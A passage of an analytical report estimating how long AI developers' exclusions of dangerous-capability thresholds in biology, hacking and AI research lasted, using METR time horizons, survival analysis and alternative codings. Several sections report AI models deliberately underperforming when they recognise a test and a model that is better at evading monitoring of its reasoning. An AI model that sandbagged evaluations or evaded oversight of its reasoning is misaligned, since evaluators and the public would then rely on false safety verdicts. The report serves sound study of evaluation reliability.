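| METR, software, 131 days | 18 times | 3.0 times |
| METR, software, 89 days | 72 times | 5.1 times |

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles 3.8 times in 546 days and about 1.5 times in 208 days. This would mean that GPT-4o could handle tasks about a fourteenth as long as a model at High could, and that a model at Critical could handle tasks less than three times as long as a model at High. These ratios are calculated from the intervals, so they cannot confirm them. The estimated gap between GPT-4o and High also ranges from 4.7 to 72 times, depending on the doubling time.

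METR's measurements allow a rough independent check on the 14-fold estimate. On its newer task set, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's horizon was therefore about six hours, 72 times GPT-4o's, and OpenAI still judged it below High in hacking. The gap in software task length between GPT-4o and the first model to reach High was therefore more than 72-fold, so the 14-fold estimate looks too low, though hacking ability may have grown more slowly than software ability.

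Growth also comes in jumps, because the public sees a new level only when a company releases a model. The size of a jump can be estimated from METR's curve. If β is 1, the odds of success on a task equal the model's horizon divided by the task's length, so doubling the odds means doubling the horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts at Irregular's long staged attacks, and Astra in 59%. The odds rose from 0.37 to 1.44, a factor of 3.9, or nearly two doublings. On Irregular's tests against current real systems, the odds rose by a factor of 3.5, or about 1.8 doublings.

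At 4.7 months per doubling, a gain of that size should take more than eight months. The OpenAI documents that give the verdicts on the two models are 54 days apart. The conversion is crude because it treats a mix of tasks as if they were all the same length, but it suggests that someone using the trend in July would have expected a model to reach Critical much later than September.

### How wrong the level can be

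If the estimate of the present capability level is off by a factor of k, the forecast crossing date is off by D × log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. For example, if the true level is half the estimate, the crossing comes one doubling time later than forecast.

METR (2026) reported on 20 March that it had found such an error in its own work. Its fitting procedure had unintentionally penalized steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At 89 days per doubling, a 20% cut delays a forecast crossing by about 29 days.

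Other choices matter more, and METR does not regard them as mistakes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, which delays a forecast by about 66 days. Strictly better results can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The perfect record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

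The full interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours, according to Lee. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Even an analyst who knew the exact doubling time and the exact horizon a threshold required would have been uncertain about the crossing date by most of a year.

The comparison also requires choosing a success rate, since an attacker might need a method that works 80% of the time rather than 50%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

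These problems affect doubling times less than they affect levels. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, that factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another, but errors that grow with capability remain. METR's largest corrections mostly affect the newest models, so they flatten the recent trend as well as lower its end point.

### Whether biology can borrow a software doubling time

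No comparable series of time horizons exists for making a biological weapon, so a forecaster might use the software doubling time instead. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though the time horizons were at very different levels, which gives this approach some support. The software doubling time would still be usable if biology followed the same trend from a lower starting point.

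Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 allow a direct comparison. They came out 186 days apart, METR measured both, and Anthropic ran trials of how much each improved the protocols people wrote.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 101 minutes | 320 minutes | 3.2 times | 112 days |
| Score with the model, relative to the score without it | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.08 times | About 1,600 days |

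The software time horizon more than doubled again with the next model, Opus 4.6, to about 12 hours, but Anthropic judged that model slightly less helpful in the biology work than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors.

The 1,600 days should not be taken as a forecast. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later fall could be noise. A model that recognised the trial as a test might also have held back. Protocol scores also have a maximum, so this ratio could not keep doubling even if the models became perfect.

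The structure of a biological attack is another reason to expect slower growth. Anterola and colleagues describe an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a novice has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 10% chance of succeeding at each of two laboratory stages, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. A model that makes the plan perfect doubles this to 1%, and further progress in planning can't raise it any more.

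This limit is weaker than it looks. Some stages can succeed by more than one route, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Automated laboratories and protein design software could also turn some practical obstacles into problems that a model can solve. Uplift could then rise suddenly once AI starts to help with the stage that currently holds people back.

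Using the software doubling time to predict practical help with a weapon is therefore hard to justify. It may be more reasonable to use it to predict when developers will stop ruling out meaningful uplift, because those judgments depend heavily on written tests and general ability. METR's time horizon rose from 60 to 101 minutes in the 87 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last model for which Anthropic ruled it out, and Opus 4, for which it took precautions. That is a doubling time of about 116 days, close to the general trend.

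### Defining a crossing by the slope of an index

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for automated AI research that doesn't require choosing a level. A company would cross it when AI makes the company's progress at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index or something like it, because a composite index can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate.

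The fivefold pace comes from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a new model generation in a fifth of the usual time "for several months". Anterola and colleagues take "several" to mean three and argue that this can produce as much extra progress as Anthropic's threshold. A year at twice the normal pace yields 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the normal pace yields 15 months of progress, which is also 12 months more than usual.

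For two successive models with scores C₁ and C₂ and release dates t₁ and t₂, the pace is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline pace and the releases are at least three months apart. If releases come more often, the calculation uses an earlier model for the comparison. The baseline period stays fixed because a steady acceleration would otherwise raise the baseline along with the current pace, and the ratio might never reach five.

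Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the index.

| Step | Models | Calculation | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | (138 − 122) in 357 days | 16.4 |
| Current pace | Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | (161 − 145) in 134 days | 43.6 |

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold of five. If the comparison started from Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio would be 3.29. To reach five, Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of about 30 points over Opus 4.5, nearly twice what it achieved. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, but an error of a point or two would not change the result.

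This rule is attractive because an outsider can apply it to published scores, but its main weakness is that it does not match Anthropic's threshold. A company that doubled its pace and kept it there would gain an extra year of progress every year but never reach a ratio of five. Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, when METR put the speed-up at about 1.9, far short of what the proposed rule requires.

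The ratio also depends on which models and months are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, and its baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Four defensible calculations give 1.7, 1.9, 2.7 and 3.3. The last two each cover a few months and end with one exceptional model, so they are less reliable as estimates of a lasting pace.

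A slope measures the pace of progress, not its cause, so extra computing power could also trigger the rule. Anterola and colleagues accept this because faster progress raises other risks whatever its origin. The rule is also backward-looking, since the company has already made the progress by the time the newest model has a score. That model can then help speed up the next one.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, a doubling takes about 112 days at the baseline pace of 16.4 points a year, which is in the same range as METR's own figures. At five times that pace, it would take 22 days. Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, so the agreement at the baseline is only approximate.

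### Forecasts checked against the record

In the second half of 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, one forecaster published median dates for crossing biology thresholds that closely resemble the developers' thresholds. These dates can now be compared with the companies' declarations.

| Capability | Forecast | What developers declared |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help novices acquire and use known biological weapons | Late 2025 | Precautions in May and July 2025; positive findings by September 2026 (Anthropic) and November 2026 (OpenAI) |
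| AI can help experts develop novel ones | Late 2026 | Not declared by mid-November 2026 |
| AI can help novices develop novel ones | Early 2028 | Not declared by mid-November 2026 |

The first date falls between the two kinds of declaration, a few months after the precautionary ones, which the forecaster already knew about, and at most about ten months before Anthropic's positive finding. No better match was possible while the developers were unsure.

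The forecaster based the second date, for a biology capability, on a trend in software tasks. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success was then about two hours and 17 minutes, and the forecaster assumed it would double every four months, reaching eight hours by about April 2026. The horizon at 80% success had usually been about a quarter as long, so it would reach eight hours two doublings later, in about December. The forecaster guessed that this would be enough to help an expert with novel research, but called the time horizon a very weak proxy.

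The software half of the forecast was, if anything, too slow, since Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, two months early. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, and at four months per doubling, that horizon would have reached eight hours around August. The biology half has fared worse so far. A declaration before the end of the year would still make the date right, but the expected software ability arrived first and the biology declaration did not follow from it.

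Forecasts within software can also be wrong. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the link between Anthropic's index and METR's results to estimate Mythos Preview's horizons at about 40 hours for 50% success and six hours for 80%. METR cannot check the 40-hour estimate because it is longer than any task in its set. The six-hour estimate was 50% higher than the measured value of four hours given by Naam, an error of about two and a half months of progress. Todd had calculated that a six-hour horizon would mean six months of progress in two months, but a four-hour horizon reduces that to about three and a half months of progress in the same period.

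Naam's data on real work show far shorter horizons. After Naam's adjustments, models succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates from the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 21 months at UK AISI's 4.2 months per doubling.

If that gap were constant, it would cancel out of the duration formula, because it would divide both the threshold level and the present level. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the doubling time for real research is longer, and forecasts of automated research based on benchmark trends will be too early.

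Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. thezvi also says METR's finding is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Naam, however, finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks by more than 100 times. Both can be right if researchers gain a great deal from models that still need frequent direction.

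### Where the three measures agree and where they part

The developers' intervals, the benchmark lifetimes and the doubling times agree best over short periods. OpenAI and Anthropic last ruled out meaningful uplift in biology 92 and 87 days, respectively, before taking precautions, and OpenAI's two intervals for hacking were 49 and 54 days. METR's enlarged task set lasted 99 days, and OpenAI's replacement hacking challenges lasted at most about five months. At the recent pace, each of these periods covers roughly a doubling or two at most, which is about what one would expect when people set a limit just beyond the best model they have.

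Release schedules affect all three measures, so the measures are not independent. A benchmark saturates only when someone tests a new model on it, and METR and UK AISI calculate their trends from the same model releases.

The agreement breaks down when METR's software horizon serves as a common scale for different thresholds.

| Threshold | Software horizon at which the verdict changed |
|---|---|
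| Known weapons, Anthropic | Between 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 101 minutes (Claude Opus 4) |
| Known weapons, OpenAI | Between 121 minutes (o3) and 214 minutes (GPT-5) |
| High in hacking, OpenAI | After about 6 hours (GPT-5.2) |
| Novel weapons, Anthropic | No change at the limit of METR's scale (Claude Mythos Preview) |

For known weapons, the two companies changed their verdicts within about two doublings of each other, and their margins of error overlap. The High rating for hacking came later, although hacking is much closer to software engineering than biology is. No single horizon therefore marks when a model becomes dangerous, and forecasters need a separate one for each domain. At present, they can work out each one only after a model has crossed the threshold.

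Anthropic's AI research threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Under a constant doubling time, models keep improving but the pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, never changes, so they never cross the threshold. Forecasting a crossing date therefore requires predicting a change in the doubling time, and even a perfect measurement of current capability would not be enough.

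## Combining the intervals and weighing the sources of error

Nine thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic have a known date when the developer first ruled them out, and either a date when it stopped doing so or a recent check at which it still did. Across all nine, the median time from first ruling a threshold out to no longer doing so is 580 days, or about 19 months. Other defensible readings of the same documents give medians from 478 to 754 days, and some of the errors are too poorly understood to quantify.

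### The nine intervals

Pooling the intervals requires a single definition of when an interval ends. In the table, an interval ends on the first day the developer no longer ruled out, for whatever reason, that a model had crossed the threshold.

| Threshold | First exclusion | End, or latest check | Length in days | Last-exclusion gap | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Opus 4.6, 10 February 2026 | Second prospectus amendment, 10 November 2026 | 273 | 88 | Met, on expectation |
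| OpenAI, biology, High | GPT-4o card, 8 August 2024 | ChatGPT agent card, 17 July 2025 | 343 | 92 | Precaution |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 444 | 87 | Precaution |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November 2026 | More than 536 | | Right-censored |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | GPT-4o card, 8 August 2024 | GPT-5.3-Codex card, 5 February 2026 | 546 | 49 | Precaution |
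| OpenAI, AI research, High | o3 card, 16 April 2025 | GPT-6.2 card, 17 November 2026 | 580 | 131 | Positive finding |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | o3 card, 16 April 2025 | GPT-6.2 card, 17 November 2026 | More than 580 | | Right-censored |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | GPT-4o card, 8 August 2024 | Post on Astra, 7 August 2026 | 729 | 29 | Could not rule it out |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | GPT-4o card, 8 August 2024 | GPT-6.2 card, 17 November 2026 | More than 831 | | Right-censored |

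The novel-weapons row starts with Claude Opus 4 rather than Claude 3 Opus because Anthropic had no separate threshold for help to state weapons programmes until 31 March 2025. OpenAI's January 2024 trial is left out because OpenAI named no threshold for it. Google DeepMind has no row because its record in biology begins with an alert and its wording on hacking is ambiguous. Anthropic's upper cyber tier is left out because the only dated statement found that rules it out is from the last day of the count.

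### A survival estimate by hand

Medical researchers often have to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when some of the patients are still alive. The Kaplan-Meier method handles this by using each unfinished case for as long as it was under observation. At every time when at least one case ends, the method works out what share of the cases still running got past that time, and multiplies the shares together:

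S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of exclusions still standing after t days. For each day up to t on which an interval ended, n is the number of intervals still running just before that day, and d is the number that ended on it.

| Day | Still running | Ended | Share getting past this day | Share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 343 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.78 |
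| 444 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.67 |
| 546 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.53 |
| 580 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.40 |
| 729 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.20 |

The number of intervals still running drops from six to five between day 444 and day 546 because the novel-weapons interval is counted only to day 536. It then leaves the calculation without counting as an ending. On day 580, one OpenAI interval ended and another reached its latest check without ending. By convention, the unfinished interval still counts as running that day.

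The median is 580 days, because day 580 is the first on which the share of statements still standing is half or less. Dropping the three unfinished rows would give a median of 495 days for the other six. Treating the unfinished rows as if they had ended at their latest check would give a median of 546 days.

The estimates are very uncertain because there are only nine cases. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.17 for the survival estimate on day 580, so the 95% interval for the share of statements still standing runs from about 0.06 to 0.74. The 95% interval for the median starts at 444 days and has no upper limit. Even these wide intervals assume that the nine cases are independent, which they are not.

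The pooled median also combines two kinds of threshold with different results. All five intervals for a domain's lower or only threshold have ended, with a median length of 444 days. Of the four intervals for upper thresholds, only the one for OpenAI's Critical level in hacking has ended, after 729 days. Most of the upper-threshold intervals began when no model was close to the threshold, so much of their length shows only that developers started grading early.

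### Crossings known only to lie between two dates

The Kaplan-Meier method treats each ending as an exact date, but the documents show only that the developer ruled out a threshold on one date and had stopped ruling it out by a later one. If the exclusion was sound when the developer published it, it stopped being sound at some point between those dates.

Turnbull's method estimates a survival curve from windows like these. For OpenAI's High level in biology, the window runs from day 251, when the o3 card came out, to day 343. The windows for the other five finished rows are 185–273, 357–444, 449–580, 497–546 and 700–729 days. The window for an unfinished row starts at its latest check and has no upper limit.

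The method then finds the shortest stretches that the data can distinguish. Each starts when a window opens and ends when a window closes, with no other window opening or closing in between. The five stretches are days 251–273, 357–444, 536–546, 700–729 and everything after day 831. The method divides all the probability among them in the proportions that make the observed windows most likely.

Here the proportions can be solved by hand. Two windows contain the first stretch and no other, so its probability is 2/9. One window contains only the second, which gets 1/9. Call the probability of the third stretch p. Two windows contain only that one, and the unfinished novel-weapons row could belong to any of the last three, which together hold the remaining 6/9. Its expected contribution to the third stretch is therefore p ÷ (6/9), and

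p = (2 + p ÷ (6/9)) / 9

which gives p = 4/15, or 0.27. The same reasoning gives 0.2 for each of the last two stretches.

The share of exclusions still standing is 0.67 before day 536 and 0.40 after day 546, so the median lies between those days, about five weeks earlier than the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The narrow range doesn't show that the median is precise, because one end depends on the date of Anthropic's latest verdict on novel weapons, which is unrelated to when any other exclusion failed.

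### Release schedules and the start of reporting

The six last-exclusion gaps range from 29 to 131 days, with a median of 88. For the two AI research thresholds, the latest documents on individual models give shorter gaps, of one day for Anthropic and about 75 days for OpenAI. Using these instead lowers the median to 62 days.

Release schedules alone would produce gaps of roughly two or three months, and the final gaps in biology and hacking were both within the ordinary range between models. Before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's biology verdicts in this record came 119, 82 and 50 days apart, an average of 84, and the final gap was 92 days. In hacking, the earlier gaps ranged from 7 to 132 days, and the final gap was 49.

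Anthropic's 88-day interval for AI research has a similar explanation. The company publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, so an interval that starts with a risk report can easily last three months, whatever the models can do.

The gap between two verdicts still limits how long the last exclusion could have been true. If a threshold is equally likely to be crossed at any time in that gap, the exclusion holds for half the gap on average, or about 44 days for an 88-day gap.

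First-exclusion intervals have the opposite weakness, since they depend on when the company began to publish. Anthropic added an AI research threshold to its policy on 15 October 2024 and stated in the announcement that all its models were then under ASL-2, the lower set of safeguards. The coding rules exclude that statement because it names no model. If it counted, the company's AI research interval would be 756 days instead of 273, for the same crossing.

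OpenAI's 580-day interval in the same domain also depends on when OpenAI changed its risk categories. Until April 2025, OpenAI covered self-improvement under a broader category called Model Autonomy, and the count starts with the first model it judged after making self-improvement a separate category. Counting from GPT-4o, as in OpenAI's other domains, would make the interval 831 days.

### Precautions end intervals early, late recognition ends them late

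Three of the six intervals end with a precautionary classification, and a fourth ends with OpenAI's statement that it could not rule the threshold out. Ending these four intervals only at a positive finding would lengthen all of them, by as much as 488 days for OpenAI's High level in biology. This is the largest error measurable from the documents, and it makes the pooled estimate understate how long models took to reach the capability thresholds.

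For someone planning safeguards, though, the precautionary date is the right one, because OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

Late recognition, by contrast, makes the recorded interval too long. If Anthropic passed its AI research threshold by 15 July 2026, which METR considers plausible, the declaration came at least 118 days late and the true interval was at most 155 days. The pooled median would not change, because this interval is the first of the nine to end whichever date is used. A Kaplan-Meier median depends much more on the order of the early endings than on their exact timing.

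Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have covered its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the August report used the full 30. The company can justify this delay because it allows a more thorough report than a system card, but part of the time any exclusion lasts has passed before the public sees it.

### Stronger models inside the companies

The August report also disclosed Model 2, which no outsider could use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release it. The Next Web adds that Model 2 had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests and scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's capability index.

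At the index's earlier pace of 16.4 points a year, 1.5 points is 33 days of progress. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also estimates about a month but suspects this is too low, because Anthropic may have trained the model for internal research and neglected general skills. On a test of whether a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so scores on this test do not rise steadily from one model to the next, and the 12.5-point lead cannot be reliably converted into days.

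How much this matters depends on the domain. Published models are the right ones to count in biology, because an unreleased model cannot help an outsider make a weapon unless someone steals it. In AI research, the danger comes from a company using its best model on its own work, whether or not it has released that model. Counting only published models there probably makes the intervals too long by at least a month.

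### Exclusions that were false on the day

A "no meaningful uplift" statement can be wrong from the start if the testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its recent evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

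Small losses in a test set-up can combine to hide much of a model's ability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which nine features of the set-up, such as tools, prompts and reasoning settings, each preserve 95% of that ability. If the losses are independent, 63% of the ability remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the example illustrates the problem but does not estimate its size.

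At the UK AI Security Institute, two weeks of work on the software around a model raised its hacking score by nearly ten percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of the error. If a score rises from 50% to 60%, the odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5. If the odds are proportional to the time horizon, that is 0.58 of a doubling, or about 84 days at the institute's 4.7 months per doubling. Underestimating a score by ten points can therefore cause a timing error about as long as a typical last-exclusion gap, and a developer that made this mistake could have published a final exclusion that was never true.

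Academic studies are an even worse guide to what models can't do. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that the median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is about a year of progress, since it is 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart. Among the 746 papers that gave their test dates and used a model with an index score, the gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months. This lag doesn't affect developers' exclusions, because developers test their own newest models, but it does affect anyone who cites the literature to support an exclusion.

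Models that recognise a test and hold back would produce the same error, and adding more software around the model would not necessarily fix it. Evaluators can check for this by reading the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions increased METR's confidence in the results. This check is weaker for recent models. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

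As another safeguard, OpenAI's policy says that if a model deliberately underperforms, the company should either find a test method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. An upper bound would cast the most doubt on the exclusions that are still running, since they rest on the newest models. If all three of these had become false at or shortly before their latest check, the pooled median would fall only from 580 days to 546.

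### Thresholds that changed during the count

Both companies changed their definitions while the intervals were running. The dates come from the change logs of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits its AI research threshold in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI removes the Low and Medium grades, sets new criteria for High and Critical, and makes self-improvement a category of its own |
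| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its whole policy |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic specifies that a doubling means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the novel-weapons threshold |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that the AI research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

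The May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold probably kept one interval running. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Fourteen days after the change, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold while acknowledging that it could give threat actors significant uplift. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to rule out a crossing, and the interval would have ended after 383 days.

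According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it sets a different threshold. The exclusion under that threshold had lasted only 153 days by 9 November, counting from the Mythos 5 verdict.

The 273-day AI research interval also starts and ends under different threshold definitions. Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. It replaced the policy containing that threshold 14 days later and never declared the threshold crossed.

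The April clarification may also have affected the length of the interval. In it, Anthropic wrote that its February text could have been read as referring to researchers' productivity. If Kwa's estimate from merged code is right, productivity had more than doubled by the second quarter of 2026, so under that reading the interval would have ended after about 140 days.

These changes can bias a survival estimate, because Kaplan-Meier assumes that cases that drop out of observation are no closer to ending than those that remain. If a company is more likely to reword a threshold when a model is about to cross it, the reworded cases will tend to be the ones closest to ending, and the method will overestimate how long exclusions last. Correcting for this requires knowing why the company made each change.

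thezvi expects developers to modify a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks the bar for doing so with a crossing pending should be much higher. But thezvi also accepts that if companies could never relax a rule, they would never write a strict one.

Outsiders can at least see these changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened, and that without change logs an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change is a reasonable revision or a retreat from an earlier commitment.

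### Few companies, chosen domains

Six of the nine rows cover OpenAI models and three cover Anthropic models. Four rows start with the GPT-4o card, and three take their last date from the GPT-6.2 card. A change in OpenAI's caution, or in how often it releases models, would therefore affect several rows at once.

Statisticians estimate the loss of information from such clustering with

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

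where m is the size of the group that an average case belongs to and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. Here m is (6 × 6 + 3 × 3)/9, or 5. Nobody has measured ρ. If it is 0.2, the nine rows carry as much information as five independent ones, and if it is 0.5, as much as three.

The two companies have also influenced each other. Anthropic says it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months of its own, and it cites the GPT-5 card as an example of a company using similar biological filters. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The correlation between companies is therefore also above zero, and the formula does not account for it.

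Pooling the rows hides a difference between the companies. The median is 580 days for OpenAI's six rows and 444 days for Anthropic's three. With so few rows, one more or one fewer crossing could change which company has the longer median.

The choice of domains probably makes the intervals shorter than they would be for dangerous capabilities in general. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and can be measured, among other conditions, so the list favours areas where OpenAI already expected problems. It dropped persuasion in April 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, which has no High or Critical levels. If exclusions in those areas would have lasted longer, omitting them lowers the median.

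This selection is not a problem for forecasts about biology, hacking or AI research, because those are the domains selected. It matters if someone applies the 580-day figure to a danger that developers do not yet track. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a threshold in such an area might have no first exclusion.

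### The estimate under other codings

Each row of the table changes one decision and repeats the Kaplan-Meier calculation on all nine thresholds.

| Coding | A quarter had ended by | Half had ended by |
|---|---|---|
| Main coding | Day 444 | Day 580 |
| Only a positive finding ends an interval | Day 546 to 700 | Day 723 to 754 |
| Each interval starts with the first exclusion under the wording in force when it ended | Day 92 | Day 478 |
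| Anthropic's AI research interval starts with its statement of October 2024 | Day 546 | Day 729 |
| Mythos 5 counts as ending the novel-weapons exclusion | Day 383 | Day 546 |

The second coding has ranges because some positive findings have only a latest possible date. The lower figures use the earliest dates the documents allow, and the higher figures use the latest.

Changing the start of a single interval moves the median from 580 to 729 days. With only nine cases, the median moves to the next ending if one more exclusion lasts past day 580. The 580-day figure is therefore best quoted with the range.

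In every coding, at least half of the exclusions lasted longer than 15 months from the first statement. The exclusions for the five lower or only thresholds have all ended in every coding, while at least two of the four for upper thresholds have not. Claims about how soon the earliest exclusions fail are not reliable, because the time by which a quarter had ended ranges from 92 to 700 days across codings.

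The comparison between biology and hacking is not robust either. In the main coding, OpenAI's exclusions from High lasted 203 days longer in hacking than in biology. If only a positive finding counts, the order reverses, because the hacking interval is at most 700 days and the biology interval is at least 723. OpenAI took precautions in biology more than six months earlier than in hacking, but firm evidence came sooner in hacking, where a model can demonstrate the capability by breaking into a computer.
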